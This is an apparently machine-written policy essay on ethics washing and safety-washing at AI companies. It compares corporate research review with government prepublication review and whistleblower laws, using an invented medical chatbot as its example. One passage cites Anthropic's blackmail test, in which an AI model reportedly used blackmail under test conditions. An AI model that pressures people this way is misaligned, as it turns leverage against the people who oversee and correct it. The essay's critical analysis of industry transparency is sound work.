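In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) doubted that academics were independent enough to correct what companies leave out. They compared technology companies' funding of universities with that of tobacco companies, whose lawyers had helped choose outside research.

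In 1954 the tobacco industry ran advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protect public health. By 1986 its research council had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the work was good, but most of the money went to research that had nothing to do with tobacco's effects on health. The research was still useful to the companies. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had funded.

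For the comparison, the researchers checked whether computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table covers only professors for whom they could find an answer.

| Professors | Direct research funding or awards | Any funding, including as a student, or a past job |
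| --- | --- | --- |
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one AI ethics paper, 2015 to 2020 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure is high, but an internship years earlier is enough for someone to be counted in it. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than other AI professors. The companies were evidently funding AI research in general, with no sign that they singled out ethicists. Funding was unknown for another 16 ethics professors, so the share with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

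Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledged that four elite universities do not represent all of academia, and said they could not prove that companies intended to influence anyone. They also did not test whether funded professors wrote milder papers than unfunded ones. The study is good evidence that conflicts of interest were widespread at these universities, but it does not show how much they changed the research.

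### From ethics washing to safety washing

As companies talked more about the dangers of powerful AI, critics adapted the term "ethics washing" to "safety-washing." *Beware safety-washing*, a post on an online forum, describes companies misleading people into thinking a product is safe or that safety is a high priority. One warning sign is a safety team that the company promotes in the media but gives little power.

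A company can also mislead people with accurate test results. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on about half of AI safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability and the computing power used to train them. This was true of truthfulness tests, for example, but much less so of bias tests. A company that trains a bigger model may therefore report better "safety" scores without doing any safety work. Publication review would not catch this, because every score could be correct.

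Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accused AI companies and some safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which means using engineers' terms, such as "safety case", with looser meanings. They argued that in older fields such as nuclear power, experts estimated the danger, but democratic institutions decided how much was acceptable. AI companies mostly decide this for themselves. The paper is about military AI, but the same problem affects the medical chatbot. Its maker could write a safety case concluding that a 3% failure rate is acceptable, even if nobody outside the company had agreed to that limit.

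Companies' promises are often too loosely worded to settle whether their ethics work is ethics washing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-made content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

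In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. It gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Weakening a promise may be dangerous, but it isn't necessarily ethics washing. A company that openly promises less has a smaller gap between what it says and what it does, unless it still advertises the old promise.

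### What a damaging finding proves

Companies' best reply is that their safety teams publish findings that make the companies look bad, such as Anthropic's blackmail test and OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning. A department that existed only for publicity would be unlikely to publish either.

The blackmail result is weaker evidence of openness than it first appears, because it supported Anthropic's own message that advanced AI is dangerous and needs careful developers. Anthropic could still have easily left the result out, and competitors and journalists could use it against the company.

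OpenAI's estimate carried more legal risk, but the company released it alongside a reassuring announcement of improvements to how ChatGPT handled conversations about suicide. The estimate also didn't establish whether ChatGPT had made any of the users it counted better or worse. OpenAI may not know, but if it does and the answer is bad, readers couldn't tell from the published figure.

How much such a finding should change a reader's mind depends on how likely a selective company would be to publish it too. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be open or selective. If an open company would publish a certain damaging result 90% of the time and a selective one 30% of the time, publication should raise the reader's confidence that the company is open from 50% to 75%. If the result was about to leak, a selective company might publish it 80% of the time to get its own version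 out first, and the reader's confidence should then rise only to about 53%.

These papers are therefore real evidence that companies don't suppress everything awkward, but much weaker evidence that they aren't withholding anything worse. A company can use the credibility it gains from releasing some bad news to make its silence on other subjects look innocent.

One critic, in *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, called OpenAI and Anthropic more open than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, but warned against overpraising them for it. That seems right, but critics should also avoid punishing disclosure, because attacking only the companies that publish will teach the others not to.

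### A charge that fits every outcome

Some versions of the ethics-washing charge would survive any evidence, so people who hold them learn nothing from what a company does. They assume that a company that publishes little is hiding something, but also that it publishes bad news only to gain credibility. If the company closes its ethics team, they conclude that the team was only for show, and they dismiss any expansion of the team as more advertising.

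Safety is also harder to measure than pollution. A reader of *Beware safety washing* objected that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Critics also disagree about which dangers matter. The post suggested that a company might talk about making AI unbiased to avoid harder questions about very powerful systems. Khlaaf and Myers West see the "existential" risks of those systems as speculative, and think companies cite these risks to escape ordinary safety standards. A company that worked hard on either problem could still look insincere to someone worried about the other.

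Critics have their own interests. When Campaign for Accountability criticised Google's funding of academics, Google objected that Oracle, another technology company, funded the group. Abdalla and Abdalla pointed out that Google was accepting their argument that industry money distorts research. But they had left Oracle off their list of big technology companies, so they would have counted a professor with a grant from Oracle alone as having no big technology funding. Metzinger proposed setting aside 12.5% of "the investment" for a European ethics centre and a network across universities, which would have benefited his own profession.

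A critic's funding is a reason to check her claims, not to reject them, and the same applies to a company's researchers. But while anyone can answer a biased outside critic using public facts, only the company can release the results it has not published.

### Tests an outsider can apply

*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) defines ethics washing as advertising a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. This definition depends on behaviour, which avoids arguments about motives. It also means that a company that never mentions ethics cannot be ethics washing, however badly it behaves.

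Critics of ethics washing asked whether a company's ethics office has any power. Their main example of an office without power was an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later, after criticism of its membership. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year and given advice that Google could ignore.

Biddle and colleagues hold that an office has power only if closing it would seriously disrupt the organisation's work. This is a good test for an office that the company needs in order to sell its products, for instance because a regulator requires the office's approval. But it works badly for an office whose main job is to stop dangerous launches, because closing an effective one might make launches faster.

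A more useful test is whether the office has ever refused a project, and whether other departments obeyed. The table applies this and several related tests to OpenAI, whose record is unusually public. The tests on outside checks and on giving reasons come from Wagner. The test on publishing despite an objection extends Biddle and colleagues' question about whether staff may criticise the company freely.

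| Test | OpenAI's record | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have safety concerns held up a release? | It postponed a downloadable model in July 2025 for more tests, but had released a GPT-4o update that April although some expert testers felt it was slightly off | Sometimes |
| Have staff published over an executive's objection? | No publicly known case | Unknown |
| Do safety teams get enough resources? | It promised the Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power, but the team's leader said they had sometimes struggled to get enough | Not reliably |
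| Can staff criticise the company over risk? | Many do so openly, and it has released most former staff from their promises not to | Mostly |
| Can independent outsiders check its work? | It has agreements with four assessors, but kept its safeguards out of METR's Hugging Face investigation | Partly |
| Does it explain its decisions? | It has published no rules for reviewing papers, and has not said which rule the three dismissed researchers broke | Rarely |

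OpenAI's postponement of the model is the best evidence that its safety work can affect its products. It doesn't show that the safety staff had power, because executives may have chosen the delay themselves. Stronger evidence of their power would be a launch that executives wanted and safety staff stopped. Such cases may exist, but companies seldom publicise them.

The publishing test is the hardest to pass at any company. Nicholas Carlini came close at Google DeepMind, but he did so by forcing his papers through, not because the company protected critical research.

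Biddle and colleagues also argue that a company that advertises its ethics has a duty to answer serious questions about them, and that failing to answer is some evidence of ethics washing. By this reasoning, OpenAI's silence about its rules for reviewing papers counts against the company more than its silence about the dismissed researchers, because the latter may partly protect their privacy.

OpenAI's safety work therefore influences what the company does, but not consistently. It most resembles what Biddle and colleagues call a "selectively committed" ethics office, which has real influence except when its principles are inconvenient. They consider this ethics washing if the company's conduct falls far enough short of its advertising, but they don't specify how far. By this standard, OpenAI can fairly say that it has delayed a model for safety testing. If it said that safety always comes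 before a launch, the GPT-4o release would be a good reason not to believe it.

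## Rules that limit what reviewers may remove

The leading AI companies don't appear to publish the rules their reviewers apply to research papers, but the US Department of Justice publishes its own. Employees with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit certain writing to the department before showing it to a publisher. Under *Authority of the Assistant Attorney General for Administration*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, reviewers may look only for classified information and may not try to delete "embarrassing or critical statements that are unclassified". They have 30 working days to answer. An author who disagrees can appeal to the deputy attorney general, who has 15 days to handle the appeal. The author can then go to court.

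An AI company could write a similar rule, with trade secrets, users' privacy and information hazards in place of classified information. Such a rule would have barred Google's managers from asking researchers for a positive tone in 2020. But the government's record suggests that reviewers can get around a good rule.

### Government review in court

Frank Snepp promised the CIA in 1968 that he would submit anything he wrote about the agency for review, but he later published a book about its activities in South Vietnam without submitting it. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court still made him hand over his profits because he had denied the CIA its chance to check the book. Three justices dissented, partly because he had not revealed any secrets.

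The majority also said that if Snepp had submitted the book and refused to make cuts, the CIA would have had to ask a judge to stop publication. A private company can refuse permission and dismiss a researcher who publishes anyway, without going to a judge.

Five former employees later challenged the review systems of the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Judge Niemeyer (2021), in *Edgar v. Haines*, compared review to a funnel, in which agencies collect a wide range of manuscripts but remove only the sensitive parts. His court accepted that fear of review had plausibly made the former employees write less, which entitled them to sue. But it upheld the systems as a reasonable way to protect secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's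 *Edgar v. Haines*.

The authors' accounts suggest that agencies removed much more than they needed to. Richard Immerman, who wrote a history of the CIA, appealed the cuts to his manuscript and eventually published about 80% of what the agencies had first removed. Melvin Goodman usually waited less than two months for the CIA's answer but waited eleven for *Whistleblower at the CIA*, and he believed all the changes were meant to spare the agency embarrassment. The court did not test these claims because the authors challenged the review systems rather than the treatment of any one book.

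Timothy Edgar didn't contest any of the reviewers' cuts because he wanted to avoid delay and stay on good terms with them. A company researcher has even more reason to accept cuts, because she will probably send her next paper to the same reviewers.

### How officials get around the rules

A reviewer is probably more likely to get into serious trouble for missing a secret than for cutting a harmless paragraph. "There's a great incentive to over redact," a lawyer named McClanahan told Federal News Network after the *Edgar* ruling. Reviewers at AI companies face much the same incentive.

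Agencies can also widen the grounds for removal. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence used to review its staff's writing to prevent disclosure of "classified information". The Federation of American Scientists noticed that a revised policy dropped the word "classified", so the stated aim became preventing unauthorised disclosure of information in general.

Delay is even simpler, because officials don't have to identify a secret in the book. John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, submitted a book of more than 500 pages for review in December 2019. Ellen Knight, the career official in charge, and a colleague spent hundreds of hours on it over four months, according to a letter from her lawyer (Wainstein, 2020). They raised concerns about hundreds of passages and worked through them with Bolton. In late April, Knight told White House lawyers that she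 was ready to clear the book, and one of them instructed her to wait.

A political appointee with no experience of such reviews then reviewed Bolton's book again, apparently to delay it, according to Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*. The book was critical of the president. The government sued Bolton, and Publishers Weekly's *NSC Official Details a Politically Tainted Review Process for Bolton Memoir* recounts that government lawyers met with Knight for 18 hours over five days to try to persuade her to sign a statement supporting the case. She refused. Knight said political appointees had "commandeered" the process (Axios' *Official says White House political appointees "commandeered" Bolton book review* (2020)). The Washington Times (2020) reported that the Justice Department disputed this, but the department dropped the lawsuit in June 2021.

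Knight's office based its practice partly on the Justice Department's rule against deleting embarrassing statements. The rule did not help Bolton, because the people holding up his book did not need to delete anything.

In July 2024 the director of national intelligence ordered agencies to record a reason for every decision, keep a searchable database of submissions and let authors appeal. Auditors must check the data at least once every five years. The review deadlines, 90 days for books and 30 business days for most other work, are only targets. An agency that misses one has to do little more than send the author an update every four weeks.

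The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review*, written before the order, proposed giving agencies three days to review anything under 1,500 words, 14 days for up to 10,000 words and 30 days for longer work. An agency that missed its deadline could not punish the author for publishing without approval. The institute had helped bring the *Edgar* case, so it was not neutral, but Bolton's experience supports its view that a target alone isn't enough.

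### James Hansen and NASA's press office

Government scientists who don't handle secrets face a different kind of control. In December 2005 National Public Radio asked to interview James Hansen, who led NASA's climate research institute in New York. NASA's press office refused, partly because it worried that he would talk about policy as well as science.

Fourteen senators requested the investigation behind the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008), which drew on interviews with 59 witnesses and more than 10,000 pages of documents. The report concluded that from autumn 2004 to early 2006 NASA's press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in the material it controlled. NASA's climate-related news releases fell 75%, from 48 in 2004 to 12 in 2005, while its releases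 overall fell 7%, from 734 to 681. The press office also held back a release about air pollution until after the 2004 presidential election.

The political appointees who ran the office replied that scientists' drafts were badly written or too technical. One career press officer agreed that scientists sometimes exaggerated. The investigators found the charge of political interference more persuasive than this defense, but found no credible evidence that senior NASA or White House officials had ordered it.

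NASA did not suppress the research itself. In a separate audit, none of 287 authors at four NASA centres said that managers had suppressed their work or that they knew of anyone this had happened to. Climate papers continued to appear in journals, so specialists would have missed little, but people who relied on the news would have missed much more. An AI company could create the same gap by approving every paper and publicising only the favourable ones.

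The investigators could not determine how long the press office had held most releases or how heavily it had edited them, because the records were missing. Scientists also had no formal way to appeal a dispute beyond the press office, and NASA's leaders learned of the problem from journalists and congressional staff. Some scientists said they had censored themselves, and others "simply gave up", according to a passage of the report quoted in ProPublica's *NASA Report Confirms Science Distortion*.

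NASA issued a new policy in March 2006. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lets scientists give their conclusions to the media, but they must make clear when they are presenting personal views outside their official area. These press rules do not cover journal papers or conference talks (Code of Federal Regulations, *Applicability*, 2014). The policy also created a process for settling disputes, including appeals, according to NASA's statement on SpaceRef. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, promised that nobody would suffer for appealing and said scientists could give interviews without a press officer (*NASA Clarifies New Public Affairs Policy*).

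The Government Accountability Project argued in *Illegal Restrictions on Speech to Continue* (2006) that the policy would still have left Hansen in danger. That worry was fair, but the new policy clearly improved on the unwritten rules that press officers had improvised. An AI company could adopt the part about personal views almost unchanged. A researcher could then tell a reporter, "In my view the company should warn sick users," without anyone mistaking this for the company's position.

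### Scientific integrity since 2025

Other federal agencies also adopted scientific integrity policies, which forbid officials to suppress or distort research for political reasons. These policies have worked poorly since 2025, even where their wording remains. NASA's rule, *Policy* in the Code of Federal Regulations, still included a promise of "accurate and unfiltered" scientific information in a copy checked in February 2026.

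In May 2025 President Trump issued an order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which called for research to be reproducible and open about uncertainty. Few scientists would oppose those aims. The order also required agencies to undo changes they had made under President Biden's scientific integrity programme. Agencies also had to put a senior political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations, which gives the final say to the kind of official who caused the trouble at NASA.

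That July the Environmental Protection Agency suspended about 140 employees who had signed a public letter criticising its leaders, and later fired several of them. NASA dropped a plan to host the government's national climate reports after their website went offline. It had also ended the lease on the New York offices of Hansen's old institute. Budget cuts may explain why NASA ended the lease, and the employees' letter was political criticism as well as science, so these cases differ from the refusal of Hansen's interview. They still show that a promise of openness does little to restrain leaders who don't want to keep it.

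Going to court has become harder too. An appeals court had let immigration judges continue their challenge to a Justice Department policy restricting their public speech, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2026, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to Federal Policy Silencing Immigration Judges* (2026). At that stage, the dispute was over whether the judges could sue without first using a slower administrative process, not whether the policy was lawful.

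An AI company's executives could drop their own publication policy even more easily. Writing the policy into employment contracts would make that harder, because staff could then sue to enforce it.

### Laws that protect AI staff

Several laws protect people who report dangers at work, whatever their company's policy. The table describes the main ones relevant to AI companies, along with a bill that Congress doesn't appear to have passed by December 2026.

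| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most powerful models | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | The attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues | A lawsuit, a court order and lawyers' fees |
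| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive, together since August 2026 | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Compensation and temporary protection, with the burden of proof on the employer |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security flaws, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, federal agencies or Congress | Reinstatement and double back pay |
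| SEC Rule 21F-17 and related law | Anyone with information | Possible breaches of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Fines for companies that impede reports, and double back pay for staff punished after reporting |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers, including many agency staff | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, environmental damage, and cover-ups | The employer or regulators, and the press under strict conditions | Compensation from a tribunal, with no upper limit |

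Most of these protections cover reports to an authority. None gives an employee a general right to publish a paper, answer a reporter or send results to an outside scientist.

The authority may not tell the public either. California exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports, but only with anonymous, combined information. Limited disclosure protects employees and trade secrets, and may be enough if the attorney general acts on the reports. But the summary would not help a patient decide whether to trust a chatbot.

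Many serious dangers also break no law. In the invented case of the medical chatbot, 3% of test conversations contained dangerous advice, and the rate was 12% when the user was already ill. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect someone who reported this, because bad advice about medicines, given to one person at a time, doesn't meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. Such a risk must be one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve an AI helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

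The SEC rule would help only if the finding related to securities law, for example because the company had told investors that the chatbot was safe for sick people. Anthropic's staff gained a similar protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026, because US law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. The US bill would fit the chatbot case better, because it covers a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public health, even if that failure breaks no law.

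British law already protects workers who report dangers to health, and it voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report. A tester in London could take the 12% figure to her employer or a suitable regulator. To be protected if she went to a newspaper, she would generally have to believe the information was substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and either have told her employer or a regulator first or have good reason to expect punishment or a cover-up. A tribunal would also have to find her decision reasonable.

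The EU directive has a similar exception. It protects someone who goes public after the authorities fail to take appropriate action, usually within three months, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The information must still concern a breach of EU law. Both exceptions are valuable in an emergency, but they are a poor basis for routine publication because a researcher would find out whether the law protected her only after she had published.

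### What companies promise

Companies could fill some of this gap themselves. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked them to let staff raise concerns about risks openly, but they have mostly built channels for private reports.

OpenAI's published policy is the most detailed, and it covers concerns about harm that breaks no law. Anthropic has described several internal reporting channels. In the 2024 version of its scaling policy, which sets safety requirements for more capable models, it promised that staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously and that any non-disparagement clause would leave them free to raise safety concerns. Google and Meta publish company-wide codes of conduct that explain how to report misconduct and forbid retaliation, but deal mostly with ordinary problems such as harassment and conflicts of interest.

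In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. But a published policy doesn't show what happens to an employee who uses it.

SB 53 has since made some of this compulsory. Large developers must give covered staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must update them monthly on what the company is doing in response. They must also pass the reports to directors at least once a quarter, a route to leaders that NASA did not have in 2005.

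A researcher could perhaps use these channels to complain that reviewers had suppressed her paper, but the people handling her complaint could close it if they decided that engineers were already fixing the chatbot. None of these policies appears to give staff a right to publish, and none appears to require reviewers to explain why they blocked a paper.

### Comparing review systems

A good review system would limit reviewers to a short list of grounds for removing material, set them a deadline, and require them to give written reasons. Authors could appeal to someone outside the communications department and disclose that their work had been reviewed. The system would also keep a log of what reviewers blocked. The next table compares four real arrangements on these points. The last, Anthropic's agreement with METR, protected an outside evaluator rather than staff.

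| | Justice Department | 2024 intelligence order | Google in 2020 | Anthropic's terms for METR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated grounds | Classified information only | Mainly classified information | Broad, including reputation | Any non-public information |
| Deadline | 30 working days | Targets only | None known for reviewers | None published |
| Written reasons | Not clearly required | Agency must record them | Refused to Timnit Gebru | A general reason, given publicly |
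| Outside appeal | Deputy attorney general, then a court | Required within each agency | None known | None known |
| Log | Not required by the rule | Searchable database, with audits | None public | METR's table of evidence it could and couldn't discuss |
| Right to say review occurred | Not covered by the rule | No specific right known | None known | Yes, including whether it affected a finding |

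No arrangement has all six features. Five of them already exist somewhere, but no company offers a firm outside appeal. The right to say that review occurred may be the easiest to add. METR's readers know how much Anthropic removed, so they can be more cautious about the conclusions. Readers of a company's own paper seldom get that information.

### The invented paper under better rules

Suppose the chatbot's maker adopts all six features, and its safety team submits an 8,000-word paper with the 3% and 12% figures. Under the Knight Institute's timetable, reviewers would have 14 days.

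A security reviewer could remove the prompts that produced instructions for a lethal dose. If engineers needed time to fix the chatbot, she could also withhold details of the attack for up to 90 days, but she would have to record the end date. A scientific reviewer could ask the authors to explain that they had written the test conversations to provoke failures. These requests are all legitimate, and none requires the authors to hide the 12% figure.

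A product manager could still ask the team to wait for the next model but couldn't require it, because the prospect of a better model is not one of the permitted grounds. A lawyer who wanted to replace "dangerous advice" would have to explain in writing what was inaccurate about the phrase. If someone claimed that the 12% failure rate was a trade secret, the authors could appeal to a board committee advised by an outside scientist. They would probably win, because a competitor can't copy a failure rate.

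If safety staff lost a dispute with reviewers, they could still state in print that the company had removed a result about one group of users and that they considered it important. A reader who was ill would at least know to be careful.

A log of what reviewers remove would help outsiders judge the whole company. Suppose it shows that reviewers blocked or cut results from 8 of 20 papers with unfavourable findings (40%), but only 4 of 40 with favourable ones (10%). This wouldn't prove bias, because the unfavourable papers might contain more dangerous details, but an auditor would know which eight decisions to examine. Drug regulators gained a similar advantage when trials were registered before anyone knew the results.

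These rules would not protect a study that never became a draft. A manager could read the team's first memo and move everyone to other work. To cover such cases, the log would also have to include safety projects that managers stopped after seeing results. Even then, managers could avoid an entry by never approving the study, and stricter rules on papers might make that more tempting.

### Cost, leaks and security

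Careful review would probably take little staff time by the standards of a large AI company. Knight supervised five people who handled manuscripts at the White House, and in her two years there her staff completed more than 135 reviews, covering over 10,000 pages. At that rate, a company with 200 safety papers a year, averaging 20 pages each, would need about four reviewers. Technical papers might take longer per page, but even ten reviewers would be a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. A small start-up could use a simpler process, perhaps with one outside adviser to hear appeals.

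Written reasons and logs create more documents that could leak, but the authors already know the finding, so telling them why reviewers removed it adds little risk. The public version of the log could give only the ground and date of each decision. The Knight Institute proposed a similar split for government secrets, with a fuller classified explanation that a court could read.

Company lawyers would have a stronger objection. If someone injured by the chatbot sued, a log entry showing that a manager had removed the 12% figure would be damaging evidence. Managers would usefully hesitate to remove it, but they could also become less willing to fund the next study. Legislators could reduce the risk to funding by requiring certain safety tests, so that a company couldn't protect itself by skipping them.

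Security is the best reason to leave reviewers some discretion. Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined, and the Defense Department's rules account for this. A researcher may not know what her colleagues are about to publish, as the Supreme Court said of CIA agents in *Snepp*. Security is also why a missed review deadline should not automatically permit publication of instructions for making a weapon.

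But reviewers can also use this argument to justify almost any cut, and an author who can't see the other pieces can't answer it. An outside evaluator who already reads confidential material could check the claim. If a reviewer said that the chatbot paper and two earlier papers together showed how to defeat a safety filter, the evaluator could read all three and decide whether removing one paragraph would be enough.
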